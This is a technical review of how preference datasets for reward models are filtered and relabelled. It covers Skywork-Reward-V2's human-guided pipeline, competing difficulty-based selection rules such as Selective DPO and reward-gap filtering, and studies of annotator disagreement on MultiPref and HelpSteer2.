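Before anyone checked a label, language models wrote a description of each comparison, covering the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities a good response should have, and a guideline for judging that comparison. Annotators then chose the better response. They had to check facts with a search engine and have code run to see whether it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers call these human labels gold, and labels from language models silver.

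Stage one ran for eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold comparison, fetch similar comparisons from the unverified pool, and fetch more of them where the model did badly.
3. Have several language models label the fetched comparisons, with up to eight similar gold comparisons in the prompt as examples.

The number fetched in the second step depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives the gold label:

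k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

The brackets mean rounding up. A gold label with a negative margin brings in eight similar comparisons, one with a margin of 0.4 (p = 60%) brings in four, and one with a margin of 2 (p = 88%) brings in one. An agreement filter would discard a comparison with a negative margin. But someone has already verified the gold label, so a negative margin on it probably means the model is wrong.

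Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, did the human labeling. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

### Stage two: a second look and a veto

The second stage used two reward models. The "best" model was the one from stage one that scored highest on the gold labels, and it had learned from silver labels. The "gold" model had trained only on human-verified comparisons. When the best model accepted a label, no further annotation was needed. When it rejected one, language models judged the comparison again. To stay in the data, a label also had to agree with the gold model:

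| Gold model | Best model | Language models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Not needed | Keep |
| Accepts | Rejects | Accept | Keep |
| Accepts | Rejects | Reject | Discard |
| Rejects | Either | Either | Discard |

In a committee vote like the one in Yeh and Li's benchmark, the models' first judgments determine whether a comparison is kept. Here, a rejection by the best model only triggers re-annotation, which can save a hard comparison that this model gets wrong. The gold model's rejection is final, however, so any correct label it misjudges is lost.

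Other researchers have re-annotated comparisons instead of removing them. In RLTHF, Xu and colleagues had people correct the labels that a reward model's scores suggested were wrong. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues intervene earlier, using a router to assign each comparison to a person or a language model for labelling, and report better labels as a result. Both methods use human annotators for selected comparisons, whereas Skywork's second stage uses no new human labels.

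### People check the kept and flipped labels

To test the second stage, the researchers had people judge random samples of the comparisons that the two reward models would keep and of those whose labels they would flip. They did the same for filters built from the company's two older public reward models. The table shows how often people agreed with the label after filtering, which for a flipped comparison is the reverse of the original.

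| Models used as the filter | Agreement on kept labels | Agreement on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from stage one | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

The smaller older model scores 92.5% on RewardBench, yet people sided with 43% of the labels it rejected. A developer who picked it for its benchmark score would have discarded nearly as many good labels as bad ones. Using it together with the second older model was about as accurate as using either alone, probably because the two share many errors. Both come from the same developer and were trained on the same small dataset.

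Most of the improvement came from the gold model, which reached 84% and 88% alone. Adding the best model raised those figures by 2 and 4 points, so fresh human labels mattered more here than the number of models voting.

The paper doesn't say how many labels people checked, how many people did the checking, or whether they knew what the filter had decided. If each figure came from 100 labels, chance could easily explain the gap between 84% and 86%, but not the gap between 57% and 92%. Elsewhere, the researchers write that their budget did not allow a rigorous check of the discarded data, which suggests the sample was small.

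If the judges came from the team that wrote the gold labels and followed the same protocol, a model trained on those labels had an advantage over the older models, because it had learned the judges' standard. When people relabelled gold comparisons without language-model tools, they matched the original label only 81% of the time on objective comparisons and 76% on subjective ones. Agreement of 92% with a filter is hard to reach unless the judges apply the filter's standard or the flipped labels are unusually clear mistakes.

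The second explanation also has some support. The paper says that the filter flips labels "where there is disagreement", but doesn't explain what happens when one model accepts a label and the other rejects it. If the filter flipped those labels too, agreement should have fallen below the gold model's 88%, since people would probably side with the more accurate gold model on many of them. Agreement rose instead, so the flipped sample may contain only labels that both models rejected. The pipeline discards other labels too, and 92% may be too high for those.

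### What the audit implies for other datasets

Suppose the two-model figures hold for all 40 million comparisons. The filter's results would then be, in millions:

| | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| People agree with the original label | 22.4 | 1.1 |
| People prefer the other response | 3.6 | 12.9 |

The filter would have removed 78% of the labels people disagree with and only 5% of those they agree with. But that 5% is more than a million comparisons, about ten times as many as the annotators labelled in the whole project.

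These numbers also imply that people agreed with only 59% of the original labels. With so many bad labels in the data, a larger share of the filter's discards were bad than would be in a cleaner dataset. If the same two rates applied to 1,000 comparisons with 100 bad labels, the filter would remove 78 bad labels and 43 good ones, so more than a third of its discards would be good. A developer filtering a carefully labeled human dataset therefore can't expect 92% of the discards to be bad, as Skywork found, even with an equally accurate filter.

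### How much the human labels contributed

In a test on the first round of stage one, the researchers filtered a random sample of unverified comparisons in different ways and trained a reward model on each filtered set. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Adding examples of human labels to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points.

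The language models in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the strongest models, so the result for language models alone may be out of date. The researchers say they could not afford to use the best reasoning models of the time at this scale.

Human review also added little when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. In a separate test, it improved the score by 0.4 points, less than the differences of up to 0.6 between the data samples before any relabelling. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had a written description of each comparison, and to 3.2 with the full protocol and its tools. This suggests that rereading removed labels is a useful check on a filter only when the readers take the time to look things up.

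The researchers also ran all eight rounds without human guidance, using only the best reward model and language models to filter. Average benchmark scores after the last round were:

| Filter | Kept data only | Kept data plus flipped discards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | – |
| Best reward model and language models | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided pipeline | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Flipping the labels of the discarded comparisons and adding them back raised the score by 4 points with human guidance and by almost nothing without it. It slightly lowered the score in six of the eight unguided rounds. Yeh and Li found that removal usually beats flipping, and the audit may explain why Skywork's result differs. Flipped labels that are right 57% of the time are little better than coin tosses, but at 92% they would be more reliable than the labels the filter kept. The final 8-billion-parameter reward model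 averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks when trained on the 26 million kept comparisons, and 88.6 with the 14 million flipped ones added.

The researchers didn't compare the filter with random removal, but they did find, using an early version of the dataset, that adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to the training data improved results very little. This suggests that a random subset would score about as low as the full set, and that the filter's gain comes mainly from which comparisons it kept and relabelled.

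Results on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, also suggest that the pipeline didn't simply trade hard comparisons for easy ones. In the test's hard section, the worse response has the more attractive style. Skywork's older model of the same size scored 49% on that section, the new one 87%, and the version with flipped discards 94%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, accuracy on difficult comparisons stayed flat or fell after filtering. But Skywork's pipeline also searched for comparisons like those its model got wrong, and Skywork's researchers didn't test how the filter alone affected this score.

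### One protocol and one right answer

The audit counts a label as wrong when people working for the researchers prefer the other response. In *VariErr NLI*, by contrast, a label is an error when the original annotator withdraws it. In stage one, Skywork's annotators followed the guideline attached to each comparison instead of giving their own preferences. A language model had drafted the guidelines, and people edited those for the gold set. If someone writes about a bad day at work and the guideline calls for practical advice, an annotator who would rather have had sympathy must still choose the advice. The researchers acknowledge that this approach "may not fully capture minority preferences".

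Annotators gave priority to objective comparisons with little controversy, and when they couldn't tell which response was better, the team discarded the comparison without a label. This removed many near-ties, but it also removed questions on which people divide evenly. The gold model was therefore trained on few controversial comparisons, yet it could rule out any of them in stage two. Its margins are least trustworthy on such comparisons because they differ from most of its training data.

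The other two models in the vote can't fully make up for this. The best model was trained on silver labels that language models produced with gold examples in their prompts, so its standard comes largely from the same annotators and guidelines. Sharing annotators and guidelines is different from sharing a base model, but it can affect a vote in the same way.

The researchers give a practical reason for avoiding conflicting labels. In early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text formatting. The researchers found that recording which preference each comparison was meant to express also prevented this. That might allow a dataset to keep both sides of a disagreement, but they thought the finding needed more study before it could go in the main paper.

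Losing minority views would barely change the benchmark scores. Most of the seven benchmarks, like RewardBench, have one correct choice for each comparison. PPE Preference instead uses 16,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The new 8-billion-parameter model predicted 77% of these votes, compared with 62% for its predecessor, so the pipeline did bring the model closer to the choices of people outside the project. But even on this benchmark, a model scores best by always predicting the majority's choice.

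The researchers had the information to check whether the filter removed contested comparisons more often than others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates from the stage-one descriptions that 74% of the comparisons in SynPref-40M have low controversy, 20% medium and 6% high, and that about 75% are objective. People who checked 500 of these descriptions agreed with the controversy rating 91% of the time. But the paper gives these shares only for the whole dataset, not separately for kept and discarded comparisons. Even if the filter discarded every highly controversial comparison, about 2.4 million in total, they would make up less than a fifth of the 14 million discards.

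*Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that not all the examples its pipeline removes are wrong or useless, and calls for research into why it removes particular ones. Outsiders would need the comparisons to do that research. On the paper's Hugging Face page, two readers asked the researchers to release the comparisons, and neither received a reply there.

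## Whether hard comparisons help or harm training

Skywork's researchers collected extra data wherever their reward model failed, which makes sense if a model learns most from comparisons it gets wrong. Three papers from 2025 tested the effect of selecting training data by difficulty. Two recommend dropping the hard comparisons, and the third recommends training almost entirely on them. But each paper uses a different score to decide which comparisons are hard.

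All three use direct preference optimisation in at least some experiments. The implicit reward it gives a response depends on how much more probable training has made that response:

r̂(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving response y to the prompt, π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability, and β is a constant. The implicit margin m is r̂ for the chosen response minus r̂ for the rejected one.

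### Dropping comparisons with a high held-out loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some correctly labelled comparisons are too difficult for a given model and make it worse. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset randomly in half, train a model on each half, and use it to score the other half. They do this three times, so each comparison gets three scores from models that had not trained on it. Its difficulty is the average of

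−ln σ(m)

Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the comparisons where this loss is lowest, roughly those with the highest margins, and trains on them from easiest to hardest. It therefore filters by label agreement, much like the mean-margin rule with a percentile threshold.

Gao and colleagues trained four models of different sizes on ten subsets of the data each, and recorded how long each run took to learn 300 test comparisons. The order of difficulty was fairly stable across runs. This doesn't distinguish hard comparisons from label errors, though, since any model would be slow to learn a wrong label.

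They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small, carefully selected dataset. Including the harder half of UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. The easier half worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the harder comparisons. The table gives win rates, adjusted for response length, against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

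| Training method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| All data, suspect labels flipped | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| All data, label smoothing | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| WPO, the best competing method | 24.4% | 23.1% |
| Selective DPO, easiest 50% | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Gao and colleagues took most of the competing results from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap between the first row and the last.

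Dropping the difficult half also did harm that AlpacaEval doesn't measure. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after training on all the data, and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues say the score dropped because many difficult comparisons involve mathematics and because the model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. The other three models scored 1 to 6 points lower with Selective DPO than with all the data.

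### Were the difficult comparisons mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues ran several tests of whether label errors explain why hard comparisons harm training. They first sorted the Argilla data by difficulty, flipped the labels on the hardest 40%, and trained Mistral-7B from easiest to hardest. Performance still fell when training reached the flipped comparisons, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause.

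This test can only rule out a very high error rate. If 30% of the hardest labels were wrong, flipping them all would correct that 30% but make the other 70% wrong, so performance should fall even if the original errors had harmed training.

A second test, on UltraFeedback, flipped only the labels that conflicted with the reward model ArmoRM's scores. This raised the win rate by less than a point, as the table shows. This test is better evidence than the first because it targets suspect labels individually. But ArmoRM was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it may have learned some of the same errors. Label smoothing, which treated each recorded label as 60% likely to be right, didn't help either.

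They also tested two explanations unrelated to labels. The first was that moving from one kind of text to another might have disrupted the model's training, so they mixed random comparisons into every batch. The second was the learning rate, so they tried higher and lower ones. Neither change prevented the drop.

Finally, they read three comparisons at each of three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the chosen response was a clear answer and the rejected one was babble full of giggles and emojis. Around the 60th percentile, the labels were correct but the tasks needed more skill, such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. They judged two of the three hardest comparisons to be mislabelled. In one of these, the prompt was a request for punctuation, and the response labelled as better went on to describe a ferry route at length.

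Nine examples can't establish proportions, but they suggest that as the loss rises, label errors become more common and hard comparisons less so. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled comparisons, than on the cleaner Argilla data. So the tests support the claim that difficult comparisons aren't always errors, but they don't show that errors are rare among them.

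### Larger models can use more of the data

To test whether difficulty depends on the model, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data, from easiest to hardest. They fitted a curve to the win rate over the course of training and found where it peaked:

| Model size | Share of data at the peak |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 63.7% |
| 7 billion | 71.2% |
| 14 billion | 81.3% |

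The largest model could therefore use about 1,200 more of the roughly 7,000 comparisons than the smallest. Since the labels were the same for all three models, a fixed set of errors alone can't explain the change.

However, a larger model may also be better at ranking the data. If a fifth of the labels were harmful and the 14-billion model ranked them all last, its win rate would peak after training on 80% of the data. A smaller model that mixed these errors with hard but correct comparisons would peak earlier, even if it could have learned from the correct ones. Training the large model on the data in the small model's order would help separate the two explanations. In a similar test, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion model in the order produced by a 3-billion model, which helped, but slightly less than using the 7-billion model's own order.

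### Keeping large reward differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, rank comparisons by the size of the gap between the two scores:

PD = |r_chosen − r_rejected|

The scores come from a reward model trained on the full dataset, including the comparisons it scores. Lin and colleagues justify the rule by the error that comes from using a single label to represent everyone's preferences. If a share p of people prefer the chosen response, this error grows with (1 − p)², which is 0.0025 when p is 95% and 0.16 when p is 60%. Their derivation assumes that the majority always prefers the chosen response, so it doesn't cover label errors or labels that reflect a minority view.

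They tested the rule on HH-RLHF, keeping from 40% to 100% of the data. GPT-4 compared the final language models' responses with the dataset's chosen responses. The table shows each method's best result, so the random and filtered samples are not always the same size.

| Base model | All data | Random sample | Largest differences | Share kept by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
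| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

With direct preference optimisation, the best filtered result for Llama-2-7B was 73.6%, against 66.8% with all the data.

The Llama-2 reward models trained on filtered data ranked test comparisons about as accurately as those trained on random samples, but with more confidence. Their advantage in reinforcement learning may therefore have come from larger score differences rather than more accurate ranking. When Lin and colleagues instead kept the comparisons with the smallest differences, accuracy fell below 50%.

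### Keeping small reward gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, give the opposite advice. They calculate the implicit margin m with an already trained Llama 3 model and keep the 10% of comparisons with the lowest margins. They reason that the loss changes the model more when the margin is close to zero than when it is large and positive.

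They tested this on four datasets with between 61,000 and 385,000 comparisons: SHP, Skywork's earlier preference data, UltraFeedback and a collection called RLHFlow. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models on each selection and tested them on RewardBench:

| Dataset | Overall, all data | Overall, random 10% | Overall, lowest gaps | Chat Hard, all data | Chat Hard, random 10% | Chat Hard, lowest gaps |
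|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.1% | 68.8% | 70.6% | 60.4% | 51.6% | 63.4% |
| Skywork | 78.1% | 71.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% | 64.3% | 77.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 70.2% | 73.3% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 64.3% |
| RLHFlow | 75.6% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 69.4% | 71.0% |

The selected tenth of the data beat a random tenth every time, but it beat the full data overall only on SHP. It helped most on difficult test items. On Skywork, Chat Hard accuracy was 9 points higher than with the full data, but reasoning accuracy fell from 84% to 61%. A random tenth scored 63% on reasoning, so that loss came mostly from having less data.

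Qi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). On each dataset, training on their selected 10% gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate about 1 point higher than training on a random 10%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. No single difference is therefore convincing, though all four favour their selection. Selective DPO, also limited to 10% of the data, did no better than random selection by this measure, but Gao and colleagues had warned that keeping too few comparisons leaves only the simplest ones.

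### Near-ties and rejected labels are different

A small absolute gap means that a model sees little difference between two responses. A large negative margin means that it sees a clear difference and thinks the label is the wrong way round. Both have a fairly high loss, so both can count as hard. Suppose that one model gives five comparisons these margins, and each rule keeps two of them (the numbers are invented):

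| Margin | Slope of the loss | Highest margin | Largest absolute gap | Lowest margin | Smallest absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 0.98 | drop | keep | keep | drop |
| −0.2 | 0.55 | drop | drop | keep | keep |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | drop | drop | drop | keep |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | keep | drop | drop | drop |
| 5.0 | 0.01 | keep | keep | drop | drop |

Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO resembles a rule that keeps the pairs with the "highest margin". Lin and colleagues keep those with the "largest absolute gap", and Qi and colleagues keep those with the "lowest margin". Lin and colleagues seem to agree with Gao and colleagues, but their rule also keeps the pairs whose scores most strongly contradict the labels, as Qi and colleagues' rule does.

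Removing a near-tie probably does little harm, but a label that the reward models strongly reject may be a damaging error or belong to a valuable comparison. A rule based on absolute gaps treats such a label the same as one they strongly accept.

Qi and colleagues say they rank comparisons by the signed gap, but their argument covers only positive gaps. If more than a tenth of the gaps in a dataset are negative, their selection of the lowest 10% contains no near-ties with positive gaps. On SHP, overall accuracy fell from 70.6% to 62.8% when they kept only the lowest 5% instead of the lowest 10%. The smaller selection still held about 19,000 comparisons, so a lack of data is an unlikely explanation. A concentration of label errors among the lowest-ranked comparisons is more plausible.

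Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, wanted to select comparisons with a large margin under a reward model but a small one, so far, under the language model in training. One way to score comparisons for this is to subtract the language model's signed margin from the reward model's. In one comparison, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct answer by 5.5. The signed score was 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the rule would have treated a mislabelled comparison as especially valuable.

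Using absolute gaps instead gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, which is below average. GPT-4 agreed notably more often with the labels selected by the absolute version. Huang and colleagues used the absolute version to keep 40% of two datasets labelled by ArmoRM, and the selected data beat a random 40% on AlpacaEval by 2.5 points with Llama 3 and 6.2 points with Gemma 2. The absolute version also gives a low score to comparisons that the language model confidently gets wrong, so it loses some hard comparisons along with the errors. *Less is More* (2025), by contrast, gives low priority to any comparison with a small margin from either source.

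### What can explain the disagreement

Model capacity explains some of the difference between Qi and colleagues' results and Gao and colleagues', but Qi and colleagues' reward models were smaller than any model in Gao and colleagues' size experiment and still learned from the comparisons with the lowest gaps. Noise in the data can't be the whole explanation either, because both groups used UltraFeedback, but it does affect which comparisons are useful. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports that low-gap comparisons are informative when their rankings are reliable, while training on noisier data requires clear comparisons to offset the errors. A threshold that worked well on one of its datasets gave worse results on another.

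The choice of scoring model may matter more. Gao and colleagues used models trained on other parts of the same dataset, whereas Qi and colleagues used an outside model. When Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the lowest gaps, it reached 70.5% accuracy on RewardBench, against 68.0% for a random tenth. Wang and colleagues had scored HH-RLHF with an ensemble trained on the same data, and models trained on the lowest tenths did worse than chance on the dataset's validation labels. The tests differ, but a model trained mostly on wrong labels should not reach 70%, so the pairs with low gaps under the outside model must have included many correct labels.

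The size of the selection also matters. A developer who keeps half the data can drop the hardest comparisons and still have variety, but the easiest tenth may be repetitive. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* ranked UltraFeedback's comparisons by the implicit margin and by an estimate of each comparison's effect on validation loss, and found that those in the middle of both rankings worked best. Trained on these comparisons, which made up 64% of the data, Llama-3.1-8B beat its starting model 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% when trained on all the data and 74.8% when trained on a random 64%. Trained on only the dropped comparisons, it still beat its starting model 64.3% of the time.

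Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues address the question most directly in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model treated as always right, and measured a comparison's difficulty by the gap between the rewards it gave the two responses. Comparisons with larger gaps gave consistently better results, particularly with smaller models, and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, which suggests that a few easy comparisons can be enough if the reward scores are good enough.

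This is strong evidence against training on near-ties, but it doesn't settle whether to drop comparisons that a model gets wrong. An oracle can score a correct proof far above a subtly flawed one even if the model in training ranks the flawed one higher. That comparison is easy by Wibisono and colleagues' measure but hard by Gao and colleagues' measure.

### When the filter is weaker than the model in training

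A developer may filter a dataset with a small reward model before training a much larger language model on it. The filter removes comparisons that were too hard for the small model, including some that the larger one could learn from. Applying the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's cutoff to the 14-billion-parameter model would discard nearly 18% of the data unnecessarily, assuming that both ranked the data alike. The loss could be greater for today's leading models, but three sizes from one family are too few to extrapolate from.

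A weak model's rankings can also be unreliable. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) used reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to choose training prompts for an 8-billion-parameter language model. It compared selection by reward gap with selection by how much the predicted preferences vary between responses to the same prompt. Selection by reward gap did worse in every case, and the difference was largest with the 1-billion-parameter reward model.

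Qi and colleagues found that their method worked almost as well with a 2-billion-parameter selector as with 8-billion-parameter ones. But the reward model they trained in this test also had 2 billion parameters, so no selector was smaller than the model they trained.

Gao and colleagues found that comparisons easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one too. A developer can therefore trust a weak filter more when it accepts a label than when it rejects one. The practical course is to keep the rejected comparisons, rescore them by cross-validation with the model in training or a stronger one, and choose the cutoff again. This takes modest compute for small models; Gao and colleagues report about 8 GPU-hours for Selective DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model. Rescoring is impossible if the developer has deleted the rejected comparisons or downloaded a dataset that was already filtered.

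## Comparisons on which people disagree

Careful readers often disagree about which response is better, though arguments about whether to keep hard comparisons usually assume that one really is. A dataset with one label per comparison can't show these disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets whose creators had collected several labels for every comparison but had at first published only the combined result.

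### How often annotators disagree

In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 comparisons. They either called a tie or picked the better response and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000 comparisons by scoring the helpfulness of both responses from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

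"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" defines a comparison as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. Annotators diverged on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when annotators always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data. HelpSteer2's annotators also all lived in the United States.

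These rates alone don't show that people want different things. If one response were clearly better in every comparison and each of four annotators independently picked the wrong one 10% of the time, at least one would dissent on 34% of comparisons. Someone has to read the comparisons to tell careless mistakes from differences in taste.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. To check the list, three of them independently applied it to 50 new comparisons from each dataset. A comparison can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%.

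| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
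| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

In a typical case, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word answer that it depends on the person. Either preference seems reasonable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve matters such as length, complexity or the meaning of an unclear prompt.

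The last row covers errors in the responses, such as invented facts, that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did. An annotator who missed a false statement would probably withdraw the label after seeing it, but one who noticed it and still preferred that response would not. Some labels in this row may therefore be sincere, so the row isn't a count of label errors.

The list also has no category for careless votes. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for almost any vote, including a careless one. *VariErr NLI* avoided this problem by asking the original annotators to reassess their reasons. The three readers here agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for each comparison (kappa just under 0.6). The table is good evidence that most diverging comparisons contain something to disagree about, but weaker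 evidence about why any particular annotator dissented.

Even so, much of what an agreement filter removes could be sincere dissent. In MultiPref, one or two of the four votes on each diverging comparison are dissenting, and these make up between 10% and 20% of all votes in the dataset. A filter that kept only the larger group's votes would remove them all, even if every annotator had been careful.

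### Confident on divided comparisons

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one version on the majority's label and another on every vote. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it favoured.

| Type of comparison | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, every vote |
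|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Agreed tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were about as confident when people were divided as when they agreed. A Bradley–Terry model can learn a 70 to 30 split from individual votes, but only if it can distinguish the comparisons that divide people this way. Training on every vote made the models less confident on all types of comparison, rather than specifically on the divided ones. Datasets of this size may contain too few similar comparisons for a model to learn which ones divide people.

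Agreed ties had the lowest probabilities, so the models could partly recognise near-ties. The two responses in a divided comparison, by contrast, often differ in an obvious way that people feel strongly about. If a reward model has learned that longer answers usually win, it will confidently favour the long answer about necklaces.

This rules out looking for small gaps between scores as a simple way to find divided comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested this method using AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a diverging comparison as more divisive than one on which people agree. Guessing gives 0.5. They also tested two public reward models on MultiPref.

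| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.49 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.40 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
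| Distribution of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Every model that gives a single score had an AUROC slightly below 0.5. Because the test sets are small, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so most of these results are consistent with guessing. Nemotron's AUROC of 0.40 suggests that its score gaps were, if anything, larger on the comparisons on which people disagreed.

### Predicting a range of opinions

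The last two models in the table predict how much people's opinions of a response will vary. The mean-and-variance model gives each response a normal distribution of scores. It treats an annotator's preference as the difference between a score drawn for response A and one drawn for response B. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference, and anything in between as a slight preference. Training adjusts the distributions until the predicted share of each outcome matches the annotators' votes.

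Suppose the average difference between two responses is zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer A and another 23% B. A Bradley–Terry model would give both cases a gap of zero. A dataset that records only which response each person chose can't distinguish them either, so the new model needs information about how strong the preferences are.

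For each score from 1 to 5, the other model predicts the share of annotators who will give it to a response. A response counts as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using such models to find divided comparisons, which developers could then remove or treat separately. This would be cheaper than collecting several labels for every comparison. But an AUROC of 0.65 is low. If the divisiveness scores of divided and agreed comparisons are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 10% of the agreed comparisons would flag only about 23% of the divided ones.

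### Losing one side or losing both

Since reward models confidently pick a side, a filter on label agreement doesn't remove divided comparisons as such. It removes the votes on the side that the models reject. The effect is easiest to see for one comparison with three votes for response A and one for response B:

| Treatment | Votes left | What the remaining votes suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | three for A, one for B | 75% prefer A |
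| Store only the majority label | one for A | everyone prefers A |
| Filter votes with models that favour A | three for A | everyone prefers A |
| Filter votes with models that favour B | one for B | everyone prefers B |
| Exclude the comparison | none | nothing |

If the dataset has only one vote per comparison, the filter keeps the comparisons whose annotator happened to agree with the models. If people would split 70 to 30 on a comparison, for example, whether the filter keeps it depends on which group its annotator came from.

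HelpSteer2 is an example of the treatment in the last row. According to Zhang and colleagues, its original public release left out comparisons with high disagreement among annotators. The release contained about 10,000 of the roughly 12,000 comparisons, so it probably excluded about a sixth of them. Annotators diverged on 24% of the comparisons, so some of those must have stayed in.

Excluding a comparison on which people disagree avoids hiding one side of the disagreement, but a reward model may still learn from the remaining comparisons that detailed answers win, and then apply that rule with confidence to questions that divide people. Identifying which comparisons to exclude also requires several labels for each one, which most preference datasets lack. The labels excluded from HelpSteer2 were later released, which made Zhang and colleagues' analysis possible.

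### Rereading 160 comparisons

Yeh and colleagues used a committee of eight public reward models to pick comparisons from HH-RLHF for people to reread. Three members of their lab relabelled 160 comparisons, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. They could choose either response, mark both as good, or mark both as bad, and they explained their choices.

A majority of the readers contradicted the original label on 25% of the comparisons and found both responses bad on another 25%. The readers failed to reach a majority on fewer than 5%. Their agreement with one another was moderate (kappa = 0.46).

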